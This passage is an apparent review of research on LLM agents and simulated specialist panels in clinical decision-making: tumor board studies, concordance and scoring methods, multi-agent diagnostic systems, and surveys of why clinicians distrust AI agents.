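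Yim and colleagues compared models' case summaries with their recommendations, using cases from Stanford, the University of Washington, the University Hospital Essen and two private data sets. They tested models from the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen families. Clinicians gave the summaries average ratings between 3.57 and 4.59 out of 5, depending on the institution. The recommendations averaged between 2.0 and 3.6.

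The models tended to recommend too much. Real boards averaged 1.8 or 1.9 recommendations per case, while the models typically gave three or more, often including more aggressive treatment. In one case, the board thought lymphoma was unlikely in a patient without symptoms and unanimously chose to follow up with MRI scans. For the same patient, Google's Gemma model described a lymphoma that had resisted treatment and spread to the central nervous system, and recommended radiation to the whole brain and discharge to a nursing facility.

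Some of the worst recommendations began with missing information. In one case, the board had asked for an endoscopy with a biopsy, but the input contained only one old report. Gemma produced a plan for advanced prostate cancer that might have looked reasonable to anyone who did not know why the patient was on the board's list.

The ratings differ partly because the researchers measured the two tasks differently. For two of the data sets, raters scored recommendations by how well they matched the board's decision, so a sensible alternative could get a low score. Clinicians had more freedom in judging summaries. A related task, which asked the models to list options to consider before the meeting, avoids some of this problem. The best model's ratings on this task ranged from 2.25 on one data set to 4.06 on another. Clinicians complained mainly about missing next steps, wrong links to publications,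 and inappropriate or harmful treatments. So the models do seem to be worse at recommending than at summarizing, but it is unclear by how much. Yim and colleagues tested general-purpose models, mostly with a single prompt, so an agent that looks up guidelines might do better.

### A board that saw the advice after deciding

Most studies of this kind use old cases. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) brought LLM advice into a working board at the University Medical Center in Mainz, Germany. Before each meeting, they gave consenting patients' registration documents to two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, running on an ordinary laptop. The board discussed all its cases as usual, without knowing which ones the models had processed. Members saw the models' advice only after the board had reached a decision, and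 they could then change the plan.

The ethics committee required this sequence so that the models would not influence the board's original decision. It allowed a change to that decision only if a model's output revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

The board changed its plan for one of the 17 patients, adding a follow-up examination after gemma-3-12b flagged a secondary CT finding that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of such improvements could be anywhere from close to zero to 29%. The study also can't show how the board would have acted if it had seen the advice first, when the models' mistakes would have had more chance to influence the discussion.

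Board members judged that advice from gemma-3-12b, the model that improved one patient's plan, contained potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings, compared with 17% for gpt-oss-20b. In some cases, a model mistook the removal of a tissue sample for an attempt to remove the whole tumor, or ignored earlier radiotherapy that was in the documents. Both models were small and had no access to the text of the German guidelines that the prompt told them to follow. Larger models with guideline tools would probably make fewer of these errors.

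### Agreement with the board as a measure

Concordance, the share of cases in which a model and a board agree, is easy to calculate from old records, but the result depends on how closely researchers compare the plans. In Mainz, gemma-3-12b agreed with the board in 94% of cases on whether to aim for a cure or only to control the disease. Its first choice of first-line treatment matched the board's in 35%. Yim and colleagues cite an earlier study of digestive cancers in which concordance was 83% for broad categories of treatment and 65% for the exact chemotherapy.

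The type of case matters as well. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* gives these results from separate studies, which used different models and scoring methods:

| Decision | Agreement with the board |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer, standard treatment, newer GPT-4 models | 80–94% |
| Prostate cancer | 93% |
| Cancer of the larynx | 72% |
| Sarcoma, complex cases | 20–60% |
| Kidney cancer, invasive procedures | 12.9% |

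A model's recommendations match the tumor board's most often when guidelines largely determine the treatment, which is also when the board needs the least help. A hospital with many routine breast cancer cases could therefore find high average agreement even if the model fails on sarcomas.

A disagreement is also hard to interpret. The model may be wrong, it may have proposed another reasonable plan, or the board may have missed something. In some of the studies in the review, the model lacked information that the board had about a patient's frailty or the hospital's limited resources. In Mainz, the CT finding that the board overlooked was the most useful thing either model contributed, but a strict comparison with the board's original plan would have counted it against the model.

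Yim and colleagues found that clinicians often gave high ratings to summaries that differed considerably from the ones they had written themselves. On one data set, the models' summaries contained about 40% of the facts in the reference by a strict count, yet clinicians rated them at about 4 out of 5. This is also a problem for TBFact, which uses the same kind of comparison. Blondeel and colleagues chose recall as their main score because they considered omissions riskier than extra details, but the clinicians' overall ratings depended more on whether the facts in the summary were right.

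Yim and colleagues also tested a version of TBFact that compares the output with the patient's record instead of the board's decision. The record supported about 61% of the facts in Gemma's recommendations, but the recommendations scored only 0.17 against the board's decisions, so a plan can cite many true facts about a patient without answering the board's question. Scores based on the record also had almost no correlation with the oncologist's ratings.

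The same limits apply to HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers with some of the strongest results so far. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, designed it to run on a hospital's own computers. The agent first turns the clinical documents into a structured case and then chooses one of three modes, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026). Guideline mode follows flowcharts for the disease. Advanced mode looks for similar patients in a memory of more than 2,000 past board discussions and also searches recent literature. Molecular mode interprets mutations. The agent then combines its findings into a recommendation with a rationale that a physician can check.

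HemaGuide agreed with the board in 81.8% of 555 cases from a second hospital, which suggests that it wasn't just repeating the habits of one board. It agreed in 82.8% of 64 consecutive cases in a silent trial, in which an agent runs alongside normal care without influencing it. The researchers found invented information in only 2 of 664 cases. These are good results given how complicated the patients' histories were.

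Even so, HemaGuide disagreed with the board in about 101 of the 555 cases, and the concordance figure doesn't measure how many of those disagreements would have harmed a patient. An agent that consults past board decisions may also repeat their mistakes, which would raise its score. In a small simulation, resident physicians who used HemaGuide agreed with the board nearly as often as senior physicians did. Residents who simply copied the agent would have matched its score, so the result doesn't show whether they used judgment in following its advice. DKFZ's *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers* reports that the team is preparing a clinical trial of HemaGuide's effect on the quality of care and long-term outcomes, which would avoid most of these problems.

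### Too much confidence in the summaries

Li, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, studied how clinicians respond to AI summaries and treatment suggestions. They asked 16 oncologists to prepare tumor board cases with two systems, Microsoft's general assistant Copilot and the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator. The oncologists were more willing to adopt the orchestrator, which was built for the task. They were skeptical of the systems' treatment suggestions but often overconfident in the summaries.

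Their skepticism about treatments fits the low ratings and hazardous advice in the other studies, but their confidence in the summaries is harder to justify. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which clinicians used a GPT-4o agent to summarize outside records for 62 patients. They rated the summaries highly for accuracy and usefulness but reported errors in 25 of them, and 13 of those errors could have affected treatment. These clinicians were looking for errors as part of the study, so a board with two minutes per patient would probably catch fewer.

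Clinicians mostly asked for practical improvements. The oncologists who worked with Yim and colleagues wanted shorter treatment histories. The physicians at the Mayo Clinic liked the links to sources, but some links did not work reliably or did not lead to the original document.

Fixing the links may not correct the overconfidence. Li and colleagues found that neither source links nor a display of the agents' steps brought the oncologists' trust into line with what the systems could do. Several of the researchers also helped develop the orchestrator, which makes this unfavorable finding more credible. The links probably fell short in part because they help clinicians check what a summary says but not notice what it omits. In the breast surgery pilot, clinicians rated the agent highly for citing its sources but rated 28 of the 62 summaries low for thoroughness.

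## Panels of simulated specialists compared with a single model

In some multi-agent systems, the agents play different specialists who discuss a patient and agree on a plan, as a tumor board does. Members of a real board trained in different fields and have treated different patients, but simulated specialists often run on the same LLM and differ only in their instructions and the parts of the record they see. Agreement among them may therefore come from the shared model rather than from independent judgments.

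### How a panel reaches a plan

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, describe a panel for patients with brain tumors. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, built one for patients with several chronic diseases, whose drugs may conflict. The two designs differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps, which might go like this for the 58-year-old man with lung cancer and a recent blood clot:

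1. A coordinating agent reads the case and assigns roles. Here it might choose a radiologist, a thoracic surgeon and a hematologist, who specializes in blood disorders.
2. Each agent reads its part of the record and writes down its findings. Some designs enforce the division of labor. In TumorBoard, for example, the radiology agent may not recommend treatment.
3. The agents respond to each other's proposals. The surgeon proposes removing the tumor, the hematologist objects that the man is taking blood thinners, and the surgeon adds a plan for stopping and restarting them.
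4. The discussion ends when the agents agree or reach a limit. Wu and colleagues set the limit at five rounds, because after that the agents tended to repeat themselves. A mediator agent then proposes a compromise.
5. A chair agent writes the plan. In TumorBoard, the chair also records any remaining disagreements.

Discussion can spread errors as well as correct them. *Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical multi-agent systems in which agents reinforced each other's biases and correct minority opinions were outvoted. In the paper's own system, Aegle, the specialists work separately, which keeps one from copying another's mistake, and another agent combines their answers. But all of Aegle's agents run on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so several of them can still make the same mistake independently.

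### Five votes with shared errors

Suppose five agents each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly, and the panel adopts the majority diagnosis.

| Errors | One agent right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 94% |
| Three-quarters shared | 80% | 85% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, all five agents are wrong about the same 15 patients and make their remaining errors independently. The vote corrects nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Adding more agents of the same kind could not raise accuracy above 85%.

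Debate can do better than a vote if one agent persuades the others with evidence they lack, but it can do worse if a confident agent talks them out of the right answer. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same errors. A panel should therefore help most when its members see different evidence or run on different models.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

The best-known result in favor of panels comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). In MAI-DxO, a single LLM plays five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the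 panel's work for consistency. After each discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or test order. If the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another LLM grades the final diagnosis. Each case costs $300 per physician visit plus the price of the tests.

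| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. The standard panel added 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut costs by 40%. Combining several panels produced a significant gain. The panel helped weaker models more, and it improved accuracy by an average of 11 points across models.

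One case shows how the roles could help. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had secretly drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital in its first round and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. He admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795.

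The panel may not have needed five roles to think of that question, however. o3 alone was told little more than to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, whereas the panel was also told to look for contradictory evidence and consider costs. A single agent with the same advice might have done as well. Similarly, the gain from combining several panels may have come from making several attempts at each case, which a single agent can also do.

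The comparison with physicians attracted more attention. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as a group of experienced physicians. Mayo Clinic Platform questioned how realistic the experiment was. It found it hard to believe that only one physician in five would get a diagnosis right, and suggested that the rare disorders in the journal's cases might explain the low figure. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argued in *AI vs doctors* that a contest between the two is the wrong question for the future of healthcare.

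The physicians worked under unusual conditions. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, but the cases came from all over medicine and would often go to a specialist. They could not use search engines or other outside sources, because the answers are published online. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. They also note that all the patients were ill, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

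The physicians' scores are irrelevant to whether a panel is better than a single model. By the same measure, o3 alone was nearly four times as accurate as the physicians.

### Panels that plan treatment

EvoMDT is a panel for cancer treatment that has agents for diagnosis, treatment, safety and coordination, and revises its own instructions after each case. *Precision oncology* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its decisions were comparable in quality to those of human tumor boards and took 30–40% less time. The evaluation included 405 past patients with lung, breast or liver cancer or lymphoma (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*). The panel worked from structured summaries, and experts' treatment plans served as the reference.

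These reference plans have the same limits as those in the tumor board studies. One measure scored how close EvoMDT's plans were in meaning to the experts' text, but two plans can be very close in meaning and still name different drugs. EvoMDT also beat several general-purpose models on safety and on following guidelines, though its structured medical knowledge base may explain part of its lead.

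Guo and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, from a study of 2,174 patients with cancers of the stomach, bowel or esophagus. Separate agents handled the endoscopy, imaging, laboratory results and written records, and another agent combined their findings and looked for conflicts. Three senior oncologists, who did not know which system had written each answer, gave the panel an average of 4.60 out of 5 and a single agent 3.76. This large difference fits the idea that panels help when their members see different evidence. Guo and colleagues still consider it unsettled whether panels outperform well-designed single agents in real clinical work.

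Wu and colleagues found that a team of simulated specialists had little advantage over a single model. They tested each of four models in three ways on four cases of patients whose treatments conflicted. In the simplest, the model played a general practitioner and proposed a treatment straight away. In the second, the practitioner first listed the goals of treatment and looked for conflicts between drugs and diseases. In the third, the practitioner did the same, then called in simulated specialists to resolve the conflicts.

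In one case, a woman taking the blood thinner warfarin had received an antibiotic that interacts with it. When the simulated practitioner answered straight away, it left the interaction in place, whichever of the four models was used. With the extra reasoning steps, it switched to a safer antibiotic, as did the team of specialists. The improvement came from checking for conflicts before prescribing, which one agent could do alone.

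The team did better in another case, that of a man with a recent heart stent who needed surgery for a lung mass. With the model Mistral, the team covered 5.5 of the six recommended actions, compared with three for the single agent. Four cases are too few to rule out a real benefit for patients like him. An earlier version of the system brought in all the specialists at the start and merged their separate drug plans, which often gave patients unnecessary drugs and raised the risk of conflicts.

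Almeida and colleagues ran a larger test with 72 real breast cancer patients and newer models. A grading model scored each answer out of 1, using criteria based on the oncologists' actual decisions. They compared single models, with and without search tools, to several kinds of teams. In one team, the main agent chose which specialists to create, and a fact-checking agent reviewed the result. Another team had four fixed specialists, for drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy and additional tests. The totals below are sums of the scores for those four areas of care.

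| Model | Alone | Alone with web search | Four fixed specialists | Self-chosen team and fact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.527 | 0.569 | not tested | 0.577 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.524 | 0.570 | 0.519 | 0.581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.465 | 0.513 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.393 | 0.469 | 0.431 |

For the two strongest models in the table, web search alone produced about four-fifths of the gain from the self-chosen team. The team scored about 0.01 higher than web search alone, which is less than the uncertainty of 0.025 in the study's best score (0.594, for Claude Opus 4.8 with a self-chosen team). The team could also search medical journals, so its advantage may not come from having several agents.

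The four fixed specialists made Gemini 3.1 Pro perform worse but considerably helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest and weakest model. Weaker models also gained more from MAI-DxO. These results suggest that assigned roles may partly make up for a model's failure to break down a problem on its own. If so, the benefit will probably shrink as models improve.

### Crediting a panel only for what it adds

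Liu, Zhang and colleagues call it pseudo-collaboration when agents restate one model's conclusion, amplify an early error and generate more text without adding evidence. They propose crediting a panel only for gains that remain when it is compared with a single agent that has the same model, sources, patient information and limit on total generated text. Without the same text limit, a panel could do better simply because it could generate more text.

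The test used 360 brain tumor cases. The main score, action F1, combines the share of recommended actions that were acceptable with the share of needed actions that the plan included. A single agent that planned and then criticized its own work scored 0.694, a panel that debated freely scored 0.708, and the full TumorBoard system scored 0.772. TumorBoard's agents enter short claims with evidence in a shared ledger instead of chatting, and the software rejects any claim that depends on itself for support. A critic agent then challenges weak claims, and a "safety governor" holds back recommendations that lack enough evidence.

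The free debate therefore scored only 1.4 points higher than a single agent. It also cost about 67% more per case, which makes it doubtful that the single agent really used the same amount of text. The two panels used similar amounts, 14,560 tokens per case for the free debate and 14,220 for the full system, so the rules for discussion seem to have mattered more than its length. The rate of agreement without supporting evidence also fell, from 0.132 in the free debate to 0.025 in the full system.

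The paper gives two conflicting scores for the system without its safety governor. In the main comparison, a panel with every part except the governor scored 0.741. In a separate test that removed the governor from the full system, the score was 0.776, slightly higher than with the governor. If the second score is right, the governor made the plans safer but did not raise their score, and the system's reported lead over the next-best panel disappears.

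Adding a critic agent does not always help. In the emergency-department study by Zhang and colleagues, an optional critic slightly lowered accuracy. TumorBoard's critic has the more specific job of checking for a fixed list of problems, such as outdated guidelines and missing test results. The agent it challenges must respond with evidence, narrow the claim, lower its confidence or accept that a human should decide.

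### Bringing in a physician

A panel's finished plan can take a long time to check. An oncologist working with Almeida and colleagues spent about 95 minutes per patient reviewing ten plans from a self-chosen team and found 75 errors, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations and 17 correct recommendations supported by wrong reasons. Few physicians could spend that long on each plan, so stepping in while the agents are still working might be more practical.

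In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated human interventions in a multi-agent medical system. A doctor agent interviewed a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for five more. The researchers looked for "fault points", the turns at which the doctor's leading diagnosis changed most sharply, and inserted a suggestion there. Another agent, which knew the correct diagnosis, wrote the suggestions in place of a human. Each suggestion named a specialty and a type of disease, such as dermatology and skin cysts.

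Without suggestions, the doctor agent was right in 50% of cases. Correct suggestions about the type of disease raised this to 56%, or 60% if they came with reasons, and wrong suggestions lowered it to 48%. Correct suggestions also tended to make the agent stop early and sometimes skip the specialist, while wrong ones led to more tests and more disagreement.

In a smaller experiment with 25 cases, wrong suggestions did far more damage. When they came during the patient interview, accuracy fell from 60% to 32%, while correct suggestions with reasons raised it only to 64%. At those rates, a physician who commented on every case would have to be right more than seven times in eight to improve the average result, compared with more than one time in six in the larger experiment. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, so the results also can't show whether a more varied panel would resist bad advice better.

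*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents HetMedAgent, a system for heart patients whose members differ in more than their instructions. One small model reads electrocardiograms, another reads reports of heart ultrasounds, and GPT-4o combines their findings with the patient's history. The physician is also a member, but the system consults them only when the agents are uncertain. Every output is a recommendation that the physician can override.

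The researchers used 613 past cases to test how well it predicted whether a patient would be admitted to the hospital for heart disease within 180 days, why, and how severe the illness would be. GPT-4o alone had an average AUC of 0.671. Adding the ultrasound model raised it to 0.752, and adding both models raised it to 0.798. Each specialist contributed something the others did not, which differently instructed copies of GPT-4o may not do.

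HetMedAgent decides when to call the clinician by averaging three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how unsure the more confident specialist model is, how much the two specialist models' findings differ, and how poorly each step of GPT-4o's reasoning connects to the next. If the average is above 0.5, it refers the case to the clinician, a rule similar to the deferral threshold of Zhang and colleagues. In the test, it referred 114 cases (18.6%), and its own answers were less accurate in those cases than in the rest.

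The score uses only the more confident specialist, so one overconfident model can mask the other's uncertainty. It also does not account for how much harm an error would cause, so the clinician may see an uncertain prediction about a minor problem but not a confident mistake about a dangerous one.

The threshold also rises by 0.001 each time the clinician accepts a recommendation and falls by 0.001 each time the clinician changes one. When Wang and colleagues simulated this with the correct answers in place of a clinician's judgments, the number of cases sent for review fell from 114 to 97. A real clinician who was busy or trusted the system too much would accept some wrong recommendations, which would also raise the threshold. After 100 approvals in a row, careful or not, the threshold would be 0.6, and the clinician would no longer see some uncertain cases that the original rule would have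 sent for review.

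## What clinicians say about why they distrust agents

Clinicians give two kinds of reasons for distrusting AI agents. Some concern the agent itself, such as invented facts or answers that change from one run to the next. Others concern the hospital, the law or the company that sells the agent, and these would remain even if the agent were more accurate. The evidence for both kinds comes from interviews and surveys, so it covers what people believe about AI and their own habits, which may differ from what they do when treating patients.

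### Whose views the studies recorded

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States about AI agents in healthcare. They recruited some participants through referrals and held the interviews by video between August and December 2025, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. They asked how participants would define an agent, when they would override one and what would make them more comfortable with one that acted independently, then grouped the answers into themes.

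Few of the 20 participants were practicing clinicians. Judging by their job titles, six had medical or nursing training or were working toward it: a physician who also does AI research, a professor of medicine who is a chief data scientist, a clinical informatics fellow, a nurse practitioner, a medical student and an MD-PhD student. The other 14 were mostly researchers, consultants and executives. The bluntest remark in the study, "we don't trust them", came from a doctoral student in biomedical data science. The paper does not quote the nurse practitioner.

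In much of the study, people who build or research AI explain how clinicians feel. They may well be right, since a founder who has tried to sell to hospitals has probably heard plenty of objections. But they may also notice technical complaints more than complaints about workload or blame. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned toward people with technical backgrounds.

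Two other studies asked clinicians directly about AI tools simpler than agents, so a reason for distrust that also comes up in them probably applies to clinical AI in general. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025. It also interviewed 11 clinicians, six of them nurses, and showed them mock alerts recommending a change of treatment. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 17 physicians training in general practice in Germany between March and June 2026. These trainees mostly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service.

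### Invented facts, missing facts and changing answers

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Twelve of the 17 German trainees had come across hallucinations, typically references to papers that did not exist, while five had noticed few or none. In the American interviews, a doctoral student in digital health considered omissions just as important, such as a drug listed without its dose. Omissions are also harder to catch because there is no statement to check.

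The tumor board studies suggest that missing facts may now be a bigger concern than invented ones. HemaGuide rarely invented information, whereas clinicians in the breast surgery pilot rated many of the summaries low for thoroughness. This comparison is rough because the systems and tasks differed. Errors in early steps can also lead later agents to hallucinate. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that rarely hallucinated alone did so at rates approaching 14% once researchers joined them in a pipeline.

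The professor of medicine complained that agents were inconsistent. When he asked a group of them which clinical trials a particular patient could join, they sometimes found four and sometimes none. An LLM usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so two runs can diverge early, and an agent then bases its next steps on the words it picked. The head of an AI startup thought this limited how far clinicians would ever accept such systems, because clinicians "want determinism", meaning the same answer to the same question every time.

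The variation is also useful because it gave Zhang and colleagues their best warning of a wrong diagnosis. Removing the randomness would remove that warning without making the answers correct. The digital health student noted that models still hallucinate at a temperature of zero, where they always pick the most probable word.

### Reasoning that clinicians cannot follow

The physician who researches AI said that clinicians want to see "the chain of reasoning" behind a recommendation, especially when the stakes are high. Without that reasoning, they have little to challenge when they disagree. All 57 clinicians at Emory rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

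Many of the other 53% probably chose the neutral option, since the average answer was 3.35 on a five-point scale. Darla and colleagues interpret the gap of 32 percentage points between the two results as a sign that trust depends on transparency. This inference is weak because one statement is about what would raise trust and the other is about how good AI is now. The clinicians in the 79% were also predicting their own reactions, and experiments on explanations can test those predictions.

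Clinicians mostly wanted explanations so that they could check the advice. An emergency physician at Emory described the right attitude as "trust, but verify", and wanted a recommendation to make logical sense before acting on it. But a wrong recommendation can also make sense. The oncologists who worked with Li and colleagues remained overconfident in AI summaries even when they could see the sources and the agents' steps. The physician-researcher said that a designer can make a user trust something that does not deserve it.

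Several people at Emory doubted the patient's record more than the model. The emergency physician said the recorded vital signs contain a lot of "garbage", and a nurse pointed out that nobody knows who entered the original information. An agent that collects its own data from the record would pick up these errors, and a clear explanation of its reasoning would not reveal them.

### Poor fit with the work, and the cost of an error

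The data science student used the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms. Someone also has to check the insurance, find out whether a wheelchair is available and coordinate the order with the discharge plan. An agent that only fills in the forms leaves most of this work to the staff. Another participant, an AI executive, said that vendors' agents work best close to the data they were built for, but clinical work rarely stays within one vendor's software.

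Clinicians rated not disrupting their work as the most important of the six factors that Darla and colleagues asked about. Strictly speaking, disruption is a reason not to use an agent rather than a reason to distrust it.

Trust also depended on how sick the patient was. At Emory, 75% of clinicians said they would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, 47% for a patient who was getting worse, and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. The professor of medicine said this might be reasonable because a moderate error rate may be tolerable in primary care, where the doctor can correct a mistake at a follow-up visit, but not in an emergency room, where many decisions are irreversible.

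But five clinicians who worked through a case of septic shock at Emory tended toward the opposite view. They saw little need for AI in routine early steps, such as giving the first fluids, and were more open to it for complicated decisions, such as choosing drugs to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to settle the question, but the two results may be compatible. A second opinion is more useful when a decision is harder, even if an error does more harm when the patient is sicker.

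### Blame, supervision and vendors' motives

A professor of biomedical engineering told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that a surgeon may not trust a tool because the surgeon is "on the hook" for the result. This can make a clinician cautious even about an agent that is usually right. If she follows unusual advice and the patient is harmed, she may have to defend the decision, but she gets little credit if the advice works. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, and clear rules on liability came first.

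Clinicians also have to supervise systems that somebody else chose. The data science student described the clinician's new role as "chaperoning" the AI, and thought checking its output was probably a bigger bottleneck than producing it. The long reviews by the oncologist who worked with Almeida and colleagues fit this view. A nurse practitioner at Emory had seen new systems arrive with little or no explanation. Of the 22 survey respondents there who had used AI in clinical practice, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust.

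In the AMA survey, 55% of physicians wanted their organizations to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it. Control over individual treatment decisions also mattered. Ten of the 11 people interviewed at Emory preferred an alert that let them opt in to a treatment change over one that made them opt out.

The medical student in the American interviews doubted that private companies could keep the profit motive out of their products. Nine of the 17 German trainees also doubted AI's independence, including worries that drug companies or advertisers might influence its answers. Staff and students at Bavarian university clinics worried about the power of large technology companies too, according to *Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models*. A physician has no easy way to detect such influence, because a recommendation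 for one of two suitable drugs would look the same whether the evidence or a commercial deal had decided it.

### Fear of losing skills

Eleven of the German trainees feared that relying on AI would weaken doctors' ability to think critically and independently, and eight feared a loss of factual knowledge. One said that his or her own memory was already getting worse, because it was always possible to look things up. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. But far more were seriously concerned about others than about themselves:

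| Whose skills | Physicians answering 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of concern |
|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 70% |
| Colleagues | 40% |
| Their own | 28% |

Trainees may be at greater risk because they could come to depend on AI before learning to work without it. Physicians may also underestimate their own risk, as people often do. Those with less than 10 years in practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%), which gives some support to the idea that trainees are at greater risk.

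These figures measure worry about deskilling. To measure deskilling itself, researchers would have to test clinicians without AI before and after a period of using it, or compare trainees who learned with and without it. Clinicians can't tell from personal impressions whether AI or something else caused a decline. For example, an intensive care physician at Emory described being weaker at examining patients than earlier doctors, and said that younger colleagues' skills had eroded further, but much of that decline probably came before LLMs. Ten of the German trainees also said that AI helped them learn.

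Unlike the other reasons for distrust, deskilling could get worse as agents improve. The more often an agent is right, the less reason physicians have to work through cases alone, and the less prepared they may be to catch its remaining errors. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that some advocates of autonomous AI also expect deskilling but use it to argue for taking the physician out of the loop.

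### Surveys about authority and oversight

Three other recent surveys are easy to misread. Sermo, a company that sells survey research, presents its own poll in *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of the public, and *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) gives what appear to be clinicians' answers from the same project. In *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026) asked health professionals who should regulate LLMs.

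| Survey | Respondents | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sermo, July 2026 | 116 US clinicians | Should physicians keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations? | 99% agreed |
| Gallup, November 2026 | US adults | Are you comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician can review and override them? | Over half were |
| Gallup, November 2026 | Primary care clinicians | Are your patients comfortable with AI-driven decisions? | 36% thought so |
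| Rao and colleagues, early 2025 | 335 health professionals and researchers | Who should regulate LLMs? (several answers allowed) | Professional associations 65%, technology companies 29% |

Sermo collected all its answers within five hours on one day and calls the respondents physicians, although they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The 99% is also weak evidence of distrust, because a physician who trusted an agent completely could still agree that physicians should have the final say, and agreeing required no trade-off. Another Sermo question is more informative because respondents had to choose the single most important safeguard. More than half (53%) chose mandatory physician review, even though it adds to their workload, while 20% chose regulatory oversight.

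The 36% in the Gallup survey reflects what clinicians believed about their patients' comfort, not their own, so on its own it doesn't support the headline of Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026). It does suggest that some clinicians overestimate their patients' distrust.

Rao and colleagues sent 22,918 invitations through the mailing list of a hospital innovation center, and only 1.5% of recipients completed the survey. People on such a list are probably more interested in technology than most clinicians, and those who replied may have had unusually strong opinions. Respondents could choose several regulators, so the 29% who chose technology companies may have wanted them to share the job with others. Two-thirds of respondents had no confidence in existing oversight, which could make clinicians reluctant to rely on official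 approval. The AMA's sample of 1,692 physicians is much larger, but the AMA represents physicians and has an interest in keeping them central to care.

### Which reasons are specific to agents

Most of these reasons would also apply to a chatbot or a risk score, but an agent's extra steps and permissions make several of them more serious.

| Reason | Mainly about | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque reasoning, bad data | The machine | Any clinical AI |
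| Invented or missing facts | The machine | LLMs, with more chances to spread in agents |
| Changing answers | The machine | LLMs, with more chances to diverge in agents |
| Unexpected actions | The machine | Agents |
| Poor fit with the work | Both | Any clinical software, especially agents that work across several systems |
| Supervision | The institution | Any clinical AI, with more steps to check in agents |
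| Blame, loss of skill or autonomy | The institution | Any clinical AI |
| Vendors' motives | The institution | Any commercial product |

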